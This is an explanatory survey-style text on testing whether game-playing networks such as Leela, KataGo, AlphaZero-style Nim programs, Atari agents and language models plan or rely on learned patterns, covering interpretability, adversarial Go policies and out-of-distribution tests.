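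The logit lens can misread a network. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for some language models, and that different layers may represent the same feature differently. Their tuned lens uses a small translator for each layer, trained to reproduce the network's final answer. It would be a poor choice here because the training penalizes any disagreement between a middle layer and the output, and the puzzles are about those disagreements.

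Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between the layers to check that their simpler lens gave sensible results. Each layer's policy played every other layer's from 200 openings, once with each color, and always chose its most probable move.

| Where the lens reads the policy | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
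| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the network's output) | 2,268 |

The policies get stronger quickly up to layer 5, then improve little until the last three layers add more than 1,100 points. A badly broken lens would be unlikely to produce such an orderly rise. The small improvement across the middle layers is harder to interpret, since those layers may be computing things that don't yet affect the move probabilities, such as where a rook could go later.

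In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then checkmating with a rook on h6. At the input, the most probable moves are nearly all queen moves. From layer 0 to layer 5, the top move is always a capture. The knight sacrifice leads in layers 6 to 8, but a queen check that loses the queen overtakes it in layers 9 and 10. The sacrifice leads again in layer 11, falls behind a quiet rook move in layer 12, and finishes with a probability of 87.5%.

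Such reversals are common. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the middle layers' rankings of the moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12. A good move can rank first for several layers and then drop, because the network doesn't converge gradually on one answer.

### The forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if some earlier layer ranks the correct first move highest but the output doesn't. To find such puzzles, they used much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, which remove puzzles that a weak network finds easy. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed similar filters and that Leela solved.

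In one of them, Black can take on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing checkmate on the next move. Every other move loses. The capture has a probability of 88.3% in layer 12, but this drops to 30.6% in layer 13 and 5.8% at the output. Leela retreats the queen to c8 instead.

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. About half of those checkmates take only two moves. The correct first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move, which neither gives check nor captures a piece.

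The figure for sacrifices is partly due to the filters, which favor sacrifices even among puzzles that Leela solves. An unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles gives a fairer comparison: 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones involve sacrifices. Forgotten puzzles are also much rarer in the unfiltered set. The published percentages imply about 450, roughly two-fifths of the puzzles that Leela fails.

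### Is the look-ahead still there?

To test whether Leela fails these puzzles because its look-ahead breaks down, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the target square of the third half-move again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single attention weight in L12H12 that links this square to the first move's target lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of puzzles, removing that weight had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Probes predicted the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

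They tested four more heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead. Two showed the same pattern as L12H12, and the other two had no visible effect.

The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, as we'd expect when the correct move starts with a low probability. In the queen puzzle, removing the one weight cut the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So information about the future move still reaches the output and makes the winning move more likely, but not by enough for the network to play it.

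### Could a middle layer be right by luck?

A puzzle counts as forgotten if any earlier layer gets the first move right, which gives the network more than a dozen chances to get it right. The early layers also favor captures, and the correct move is a capture in 77.9% of these puzzles. In the queen puzzle, the winning capture already leads in layer 0 with 45.7%, after the squares have exchanged information only once. That looks much more like a general preference for captures than finding a checkmate.

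Sandmann and colleagues point out that the correct move often survives until very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, it still ranks first after the attention part of the last layer, so only the final feed-forward part removes it. They then count look-ahead as present if patching the third half-move's square does more harm than 95% of patches to random squares. By this measure, look-ahead is present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test.

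But look-ahead could be present without being the reason the correct move ranks first. To test this, they took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first in layer 13, then removed the attention weight in L12H12. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they instead removed the head's other 4,095 weights and 5.8% when they removed only the largest of those. Removing a similar weight in another head, L13H3, along with the one in L12H12 raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%.

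This rules out luck as a general explanation, but luck could still explain the result in many individual puzzles. Even with both weights removed, the correct move still ranked first in more than half of the cases. Sandmann and colleagues argue that their percentages are lower bounds because the information can take other routes through the network. That is reasonable, but some of the remaining moves could still come from a simple bias toward checks and captures. The test also excludes the 56% of forgotten puzzles in which the correct move no longer ranks first by layer 13.

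A network that had only learned detailed multi-move patterns could also pass all of these tests, so its late layers may be overriding one learned pattern with another.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chooses. But making each move before evaluating the position does a half-move of search for the network. In the puzzle position itself, Leela estimates the solver's chance of winning at only 21.6% on average, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. If the network had found a forced win, its estimate should be higher.

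Sandmann and colleagues explain that the estimate is low because the network learns to predict how games turn out when it chooses the moves, and in this position it usually chooses the wrong one. To check this, they averaged the values of the positions after each legal move, weighted by the move's probability, and got a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate. The value estimate is therefore consistent with the move Leela plays, but it isn't evidence that the network as a whole has recognized the win.

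### A preference for safe play

Since Leela so often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers favor safe play. They measured this with Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that scores separate features of a position, such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For a feature c, a layer's preference is

Δc = Σ p(m) [c(after m) − c(before)]

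where p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Suppose a layer gives 60% to a move that adds 20 points of king safety and 40% to one that subtracts 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8.

In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favored moves that threatened the opponent's pieces and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers shifted toward moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. This fits the suspicion, but it's only a correlation, and the shift toward caution probably improves play in most positions.

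To test whether the caution causes the mistakes, they steered the network:

1. For one feature and one layer, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the output's preference for that feature.
2. They averaged this over many positions and all 64 squares, which gave one direction made of 768 numbers.
3. While the network worked on a puzzle, they added or subtracted a multiple of this direction at every square in that layer.

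The best setting changed layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share of the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles that Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. Sandmann and colleagues also applied this setting to the filtered set of forgotten puzzles. They left out 53 that were also among the 10,000, and Leela solved 71.7% of the rest. Steering in this direction also worked substantially better than pushing the activations in random directions.

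With the steering, Leela solved 519 more of the 10,000 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The steering would probably do more harm in ordinary games, where a sacrifice is usually a mistake.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These puzzles had no earlier correct answer to restore, so some of the improvement must come from playing more aggressively in puzzles where aggressive moves work. The first move is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of the filtered forgotten puzzles, so a network that played such moves more often would recover many of them without any look-ahead.

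Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well each Stockfish feature distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves. Features that distinguished them better also tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety features worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. The type of move therefore seems to account for part of the effect.

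Better evidence comes from steering at layer 2, long before the correct move disappears. This recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the correct move's probability changed through the middle layers much as it does without steering, and about three-quarters of the improvement in its log odds appeared in the final layer. If steering had given the network a new solution, we'd expect the improvement to appear earlier. Steering seems mostly to have weakened whatever normally pushes the move down at the end. Exactly how the final layer pushes it down is unknown.

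### What the training asked for

Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the search itself favors safe moves in these positions. They ran it with the original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it spent 93.1% of its simulations on the correct move, and that move came first in 99.4% of puzzles. Had these positions come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, and a preference for safe moves that helps in most games carried over to positions where it doesn't.

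The final layer still adds about 600 Elo points over layer 13. In normal use, the search also corrects most of the final layer's mistakes. The next table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the full engine plays the correct first move with the usual policy and with the layer 13 policy.

| Positions the engine may examine | Usual policy | Layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
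| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When the engine can examine only one position, it plays the policy's top move, so the zero result follows from how Sandmann and colleagues chose the puzzles. The final layer makes these moves harder for the search to find, but the difference almost disappears with enough search.

Forgotten puzzles also appeared in several other Leela networks of different sizes and from different training runs. The steering and look-ahead experiments used only one network.

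### Judging an agent by its moves or by its activations

Leela never plays the winning move in these 8,648 puzzles, but the patching results show look-ahead in most of them. An evaluator who looked only at the moves would count every puzzle as a failure to look ahead, while one who looked only at the patching results might expect Leela to play the winning move. An agent that plays a wrong move may still have a plan, but finding a plan in its activations doesn't prove that the plan decides what it does.

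Whether a plan influences an agent's behavior also depends on what we measure. In the queen puzzle, the look-ahead influences the output by raising the winning move's probability from 1.0% to 5.8%. But an agent that always plays its most probable move would make the same mistake with or without the look-ahead. Editing the plan, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, tests its influence more directly.

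Removing an agent's plan is most informative in positions where the plan and the agent's habits favor different moves. If both favor the same move, the agent will often play it even without the plan.

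## Testing game networks on changed games and unusual opponents

Researchers can also test whether an agent is planning or following habit without looking inside its network. They train the agent on one version of a game and test it on another, where its usual move is no longer the best. Moving the reward and shutting the door in the ring of seven rooms were changes of this kind.

### What each kind of change tests

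| Change | What stays the same | An agent that relies on patterns | An agent that plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual position | Rules and goal | Plays well only where its patterns still fit | Works out the consequences as usual |
| New starting position | Rules and goal | Plays its usual opening moves, and recovers if the game reaches familiar ground | Loses any memorized openings, but can calculate from the first move |
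| New goal | How the pieces move | Keeps pursuing the old goal | Pursues the new goal, if it has been given one |
| New rule | The goal | Plays moves that worked under the old rule | Adjusts, if its model includes the new rule |
| Unusual opponent | Rules, goal and starting position | Gives its usual replies, even where they lose | Avoids a trap that lies within its planning depth |

The "ifs" in the last column are the main difficulty with these tests. A planner needs a correct model of the rules and the right goal. Unless it can search to the end of the game, it also needs a value estimate that works in the positions it reaches. Changing the game can spoil any of these. For example, a chess program might search four half-moves ahead and then count the pieces. In a variant where the aim is to lose your own pieces, it would search just as deeply but choose terrible moves until someone changed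 the scoring. The planner in the ring had a similar problem when its model didn't show that a door was shut.

A network can also pass a test without planning, because a stored pattern for checkmate on the back rank works just as well in a game that began from an unusual position. A network may do worse at a variant only because the variant is harder for everyone, so researchers need a comparison player that is known to plan, or at least one that doesn't rely on the same patterns.

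### A chess network in positions removed from its training

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) controlled what their network saw in training. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the positions that Ruoss and colleagues had labeled with Stockfish. The network predicts Stockfish's best move directly, without first trying out each legal move. It chooses from 1,968 possible moves and nothing stops it from picking an illegal one, so it has to learn the rules from examples.

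Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions, those in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. Both can happen only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The test positions are therefore out-of-distribution in their combinations of pieces, though each piece moves as usual. The researchers also tested Chess960 starting positions, which shuffle the back row, and artificial boards with up to 15 white knights.

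| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-color bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
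| 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network still followed the rules in unusual positions, making only four illegal moves in the 1,000 puzzles. All four were with pinned pieces, which can't move because that would expose their own king. The network usually handled pins correctly, since 342 of the puzzles had a pinned piece on the board. This is good evidence that the network didn't just memorize which moves are legal in which positions. But legal play isn't evidence of planning, because a player can make legal moves without considering where they lead.

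Move quality is harder to judge. The network did almost as well on the unusual puzzles as on ordinary ones, but agreed with Stockfish much less often in the unusual game positions. Mészáros and colleagues point out that a puzzle has one clearly best move, while a game position may have several good ones. A player with three queens, or on one of the boards full of knights, can often win in many ways, so a move that Stockfish ranks twelfth may still be fine. The puzzles are therefore the better measure, although in some the extra piece may be irrelevant to the solution, and an ordinary tactical pattern would be enough to solve them.

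In the Chess960 starting positions, the top-ten figure overstates the network's skill. A player has at most 20 legal first moves, and only 12 are knight moves or two-square pawn moves. If Stockfish's top ten all came from those 12, picking one of the 12 at random would succeed 83% of the time. The network moved the d-pawn two squares in 360 of the 959 positions and the c-pawn two squares in 335. Stockfish chose these moves 150 and 117 times, and spread its choices much more evenly over the other pawns. A program that always pushed the d-pawn two squares would have matched Stockfish's first choice 15.6% of the time, not far below the network's 22.7%. The network's choices look largely like an opening habit from ordinary chess.

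### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels, with 100 games between each pair of players. The tournaments included Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, so they used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports chess variants.

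| Game | Place among six players | Tournament score | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Third | 61% | 1550 |
| Chess960 | Fifth | 36% | 1571 |
| Horde | Sixth | 15% | 1178 |

The fall from 61% to 36% corresponds to about 180 Elo points. The engines also had to play Chess960, so the fall can't just mean that Chess960 is harder for everyone. Poor opening moves can't explain it either, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 tournament, and the standard games began from published openings. The network fell behind in the positions that came afterward, so its strength depended partly on familiar middle games as well as familiar openings.

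The network's Lichess ratings seem to contradict this, since they were about the same in both games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and patterns, so both the network and its opponents got worse, whereas Stockfish searches the same way whatever the starting position.

This is plausible, but their own records make it a weak explanation. On Lichess, the network played people in only 14% of its standard games and 57% of its Chess960 games, and bots in the rest. Its average opponent was rated 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. The second figure is odd because, under the Elo formula, a player rated 1571 should score about 6% against opponents rated 2041, but the network scored 30%. This is most likely because its opponents ranged from very weak to very strong, so the average is a poor guide to any one opponent's strength. The network's two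 ratings also aren't on the same scale, since 1550 was better than 48.5% of players in standard chess, while 1571 was better than 42.9% in Chess960.

An earlier result also counts against the explanation. The 9-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues tested on Lichess lost about 500 rating points when it switched from standard chess to Chess960. If losing openings hurts a network and its opponents equally, that network's rating should have held up too. A proper test would have the same people and the same bots play the network at both games, and would report the results against people and bots separately.

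Black's goal in Horde is to capture every pawn, but the network's input describes only the position. A perfect planner with the same input wouldn't have this information either. Fairy-Stockfish's programmers, by contrast, wrote the goal into their engine. The network's poor results therefore don't show that it can't plan for a new goal.

Its few wins don't show that it can, either. The network won 31 of 250 games as White and apparently 45 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table and the 15% score imply that 76 is the total for both colors. Mészáros and colleagues take the network's better results with Black as a sign that it learned that capturing is useful. But capturing undefended pawns is a good habit in ordinary chess, and a difference of 14 wins could easily be due to chance.

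### A weak strategy that beats KataGo

An opponent can lead an agent into unfamiliar positions without any change to the rules. The best-known case is KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search and plays far better than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a group of connected stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it.

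Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to do nothing but beat KataGo:

1. The adversary played games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
2. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as it did.
3. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, and then to versions with more search, as its results improved.

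The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary.

The new adversary used a different trick: it lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond in time to save it. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

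The attack worked even when KataGo searched extensively. At 4,096 visits per move (roughly the number of simulations), KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

The adversary loses to amateurs, who easily defend their rings. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without computer help, beat a highly ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional would almost never lose with that advantage.

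### Defenses and newer attacks

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings, and KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against this defense and two others.

| Defense | New adversary's win rate | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
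|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with newer attacks added, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| A transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

All four adversaries again used rings, with differences in size and shape that hardly matter to a person. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might judge whether a group is safe by a local procedure that breaks down on large groups. The transformer was a test of this explanation because it doesn't have to pass information from neighbor to neighbor, and it was vulnerable too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that builds such positions.

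They also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it became much less effective with more search.

Defending against any one attack takes little effort, and so far finding another has also taken fairly little. These results cover KataGo only up to May 2024, and because beating each defended version required training a new adversary, the win rates shouldn't be assumed to apply to later versions.

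### What the defeats say about planning

KataGo plans, since its search examines millions of positions per move and meets all three conditions for planning. It can still lose to an amateur's trick, so such a loss doesn't prove that an agent isn't planning.

The fault lies in the evaluation. During most of a losing game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. Suppose the ring will fall in sixteen half-moves and the search reaches ten. Every line then ends in a position where the ring is still on the board, the network rates each of these positions at 99%, and the search returns 99%. Searching more lines of the same length won't help. Only lines that reach the capture will correct the estimate, and KataGo rarely explores them because its policy network considers the necessary moves unimportant. (The sixteen and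 ten are invented, but the adversary's slowly falling win rate with more search fits this account.)

An adversarial defeat therefore shows that an agent has a blind spot, and how the attack's success rate changes with more search gives some idea of where it is. The attack with the two stones probably becomes less effective because the moves that punish it come soon enough for a larger search to find them.

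The adversary's wins also aren't good evidence that it plans well. Giving it more than 600 visits per move didn't help and may have hurt, so its success doesn't seem to depend on looking far ahead.

### A children's game that self-play doesn't master

Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (March 2026) connected these blind spots in Go to a category of games on which the AlphaZero training method fails. The article draws on *Impartial Games* by Zhou and Riis (2022), which the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2026. In an impartial game, both players have the same moves available in every position. Their example is Nim, where players take turns removing any number of counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

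Nim has a complete solution. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) | 2 (even) | 5 (odd) |

If every column is even, the player to move is losing, because any move makes at least one column odd and the opponent can always make them all even again. Here two columns are odd, so the player to move can win by taking the whole heap of 9, which makes every column even.

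Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program and trained it on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its value estimate correctly distinguished winning positions from losing ones about 90% of the time with five heaps and somewhat over 60% of the time with six. With seven heaps, the value estimate's accuracy was close to chance, and the policy network was hardly better than choosing moves at random.

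The difficulty is parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. With four heaps that each hold one counter or none, the player to move wins if the total is odd. If one heap is hidden, the other three give no information about who is winning. In chess, by contrast, a player who is a queen ahead on the visible part of the board is probably winning, whatever the hidden part contains. Networks learn by finding and refining partial clues like this, which parity doesn't provide.

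In self-play, a value estimate no better than a guess gives the search no useful guidance, so the search picks poor moves. The policy network learns from those moves, and the value estimate learns from games in which winning positions often ended in losses, so the next round of training starts with a network no better than the previous one.

The search couldn't make up for this. From heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of 9, but the policy network gave taking 8 a probability of 97.4%. After 4.2 million simulations, the winning move had received 0.00021% of them, or about nine. Five-heap Nim has only 3,840 positions, so an exhaustive search that remembered its results would solve the game almost at once. The program had the correct rules and far more computation than it needed, but it spent nearly all of that computation on the wrong moves. In another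 position, with six heaps, the search eventually overcame a bad policy, and 99.1% of its simulations went to the winning move.

Meanwhile, the programs kept getting better at beating earlier versions of themselves, although the seven-heap program eventually stopped improving. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. A champion can win by steering every game into positions it knows. Tests with changed positions measure something closer to expertise, and the KataGo attacks show that a champion can be far from an expert.

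### Whether parity is to blame

Zhou and Riis ran two controls on the five-heap game. In the first, they replaced the networks with lookup tables and kept the rest of the training the same. The table of moves became about twice as accurate as the policy network, while the table of values did about as well as the value network. So the training method can work on a small board, and memorization worked better for choosing moves than a network meant to generalize.

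In the second control, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, and a player with no counters left to take lost. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, so parity no longer matters. The network learned this within ten rounds of training, which shows that the program and its board representation worked. But the strategy is so easy that many differences between the games other than parity could explain the quick success.

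They also used a fairly small recurrent network and acknowledge that other designs might do better. Giving the network more information helps. *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) and a related demonstration, Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, give the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose every column was even before the opponent moved. Only one heap has changed, so the network can work out from that heap alone which columns are now odd, and learn a rule for making them even again without counting across the whole board. This works only if the previous position was a losing one for the opponent.

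Zhou and Riis also gave Leela a chess endgame built to work like a small game of Nim. The policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. But the value estimate for the winning move was correct, so the search switched to that move after only a few positions. In seven-heap Nim, by contrast, the policy and the value estimate were both useless.

Perfect play in Nim wouldn't be evidence of planning, though, because someone who knows the rule about even columns can win every winnable game without looking ahead. The program that searched four million times was planning, although it did so badly.

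### Atari games made easier

A drop in an agent's performance on a changed game is hard to interpret if the change made the game harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making Atari games easier. Their tool, HackAtari, changes values in a game's memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw.

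Blüml and colleagues' clearest example is Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, but they made it stand still while the ball traveled toward the agent. This doesn't make the ball harder to return, but earlier work had found that agents do worse when the computer's paddle stops following the ball. The agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as if the agent was following the ball.

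Blüml and colleagues then compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games. The people practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game and the changed version for 15 minutes each. Their scores rose in 13 games, and rose by a lot in 11 of those. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other standard agents did worse.

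These numbers overstate how fragile the agents are in general, because the researchers picked changes that had already hurt most of the agents and that they expected people to handle. People were also still learning the games, so some of their improvement could have come from practice. But every type of agent did worse on a larger set of about 30 changes, and people's practice can't explain why an agent fails to cross a road with no moving cars.

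Some of the failures could come from perception, since an agent that learned from pixels may not recognize an object in a new color, however well it plans. To check this, Blüml and colleagues tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Color changes had little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores considerably. The best of them, which use decision trees, lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

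*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the HackAtari changes to agents trained on the original versions of 13 games, and *JAXtari* (2026) provides fast Atari-style games that researchers can edit directly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs a simpler test every million training steps, changing the colors of the bricks in Breakout to compare how robust different learning methods are.

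The Atari results are good evidence that agents learn shortcuts but weaker evidence about planning, since most of these agents had no explicit model or search. A planner could fail in the same way. If cars moved in every game it trained on, its model may predict that the stopped cars are about to move, so it will sensibly wait for a gap.

Researchers can check for this by testing the model separately. For example, in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), researchers freeze a trained agent's learned model of the game, train a new policy entirely inside that model, and then test that policy in the real game. If the new policy plays badly, the model may be poor even though the original agent played well.

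For a changed game, a more direct check would be to record what the model predicts the stopped cars will do. If it predicts that they will move, the agent's waiting isn't evidence against planning. If it correctly predicts that they will stay still and the agent waits anyway, the prediction isn't guiding the agent's choice.

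## Testing language models on unfamiliar positions and disguised games

Mészáros and colleagues removed certain kinds of position from their chess network's training data, so they knew which kinds were new to it. Researchers can't do this with a commercial language model, which is trained on an enormous and mostly secret collection of text. That text probably includes opening manuals, annotated grandmaster games and explanations of how to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe. When the model produces a good move, it may have worked the move out or taken it from that text.

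Unlike the game networks, language models can write out their reasoning before they move. This is an advantage in testing, because researchers can read the reasoning and control how much of it the model writes.

### Common, unfamiliar and random chess positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, got around the secrecy by estimating how familiar a position is likely to be. They built three sets of 500 positions:

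1. Common positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. They come from well-known openings, which the models have very likely read about.
2. Unfamiliar positions come from playing 20 random half-moves from the start of a game. None is in the database, but most of the pieces are still on the board and the positions still resemble openings.
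3. Random positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most of them would never come up in a real game.

Each model received a position as a line of text and had to reply with one move. Stockfish then measured the move's centipawn loss, the value it gave away in hundredths of a pawn:

loss = min(1,000, max(0, value before the move − value after it))

The best move has a loss of 0, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as allowing checkmate.

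In one random position, White is in check but has a pawn on b7 that is about to become a queen. Stockfish moves the king to b6 and rates White 3.24 pawns ahead. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, which is illegal because it leaves the king in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning legally captured a piece with a knight, but this let Black's queen give a check that stops the pawn. The move lowered White's evaluation by 9.92 pawns, leaving White almost seven pawns behind.

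Pleiss and colleagues tested the GPT models in September and October 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Model | Common | Unfamiliar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 55.5 (3.0%) | 440.8 (21.0%) | 838.0 (65.0%) |
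| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9.3 (0%) | 69.5 (0%) | 286.8 (12.4%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 (0.2%) | 207.2 (8.2%) | 728.6 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8 (2.2%) | 434.1 (17.0%) | 829.7 (72.0%) |

(The models gave every move in two notations, and the GPT-5 rows use a different one from the other rows. In the notation that Pleiss and colleagues use for their main results, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost 11.7 centipawns on average in common positions and 298.8 in random ones.)

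Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models depend on familiar patterns and fail to apply the rules reliably without them. The scores are from 2025 and early 2026 and may not hold for current models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released much stronger ones since then.

### Random positions are harder as well as stranger

Pleiss and colleagues measure what they call the generalization gap by dividing the average loss in random positions by the average loss in common ones. A ratio of 1 would mean the model plays equally well in both. GPT-5's ratio was about 16 with minimal reasoning and 25 with moderate reasoning, so by this measure more reasoning widened the gap.

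But reasoning improved GPT-5's play in every kind of position. The published percentages imply that its average loss fell from about 850 to 299 in random positions and from about 51 to 12 in common ones. The ratio of random-position loss to common-position loss rose only because the common-position loss was already small and shrank by a larger percentage. A model that played openings perfectly would have an infinite ratio, however well it played elsewhere.

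Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela with its search, limited to two seconds per position. Leela learned from games against itself and made no illegal moves, yet its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the three sets, a ratio of nearly 14. That gap is almost as large as GPT-5's with minimal reasoning, even though Leela certainly searches. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity, since Leela's network hasn't trained on boards with randomly placed pieces either. But pieces on random squares are often already attacking each other, so one careless move can lose a queen, while a quiet opening usually has several good moves.

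Checks complicate the evidence from illegal moves, which Pleiss and colleagues consider their most robust result. Illegal moves look like better evidence because the rules are the same in every position, but the player to move is in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check has few legal moves and has to notice the attack first, which is hard to do from a line of text. For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the published rates work out to about 59 illegal moves in the 270 random positions with a check and only two in the other 230.

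Even in positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in unfamiliar positions to 51.7% in random ones. For Claude, 200 of the 500 answers for random positions hit a length limit, and those without a legal move counted as illegal. Excluding all 200 lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%.

Pleiss and colleagues had no human comparison group. They argue that people who know the rules should get slower on strange boards but not break the rules more often, and they cite an experiment in which players detecting checks made errors less than 1% of the time, even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols. That experiment changed the symbols and asked a much simpler question. Since even masters remember random boards poorly, a fairer comparison would be with people who read the position as text and answer without setting up a board.

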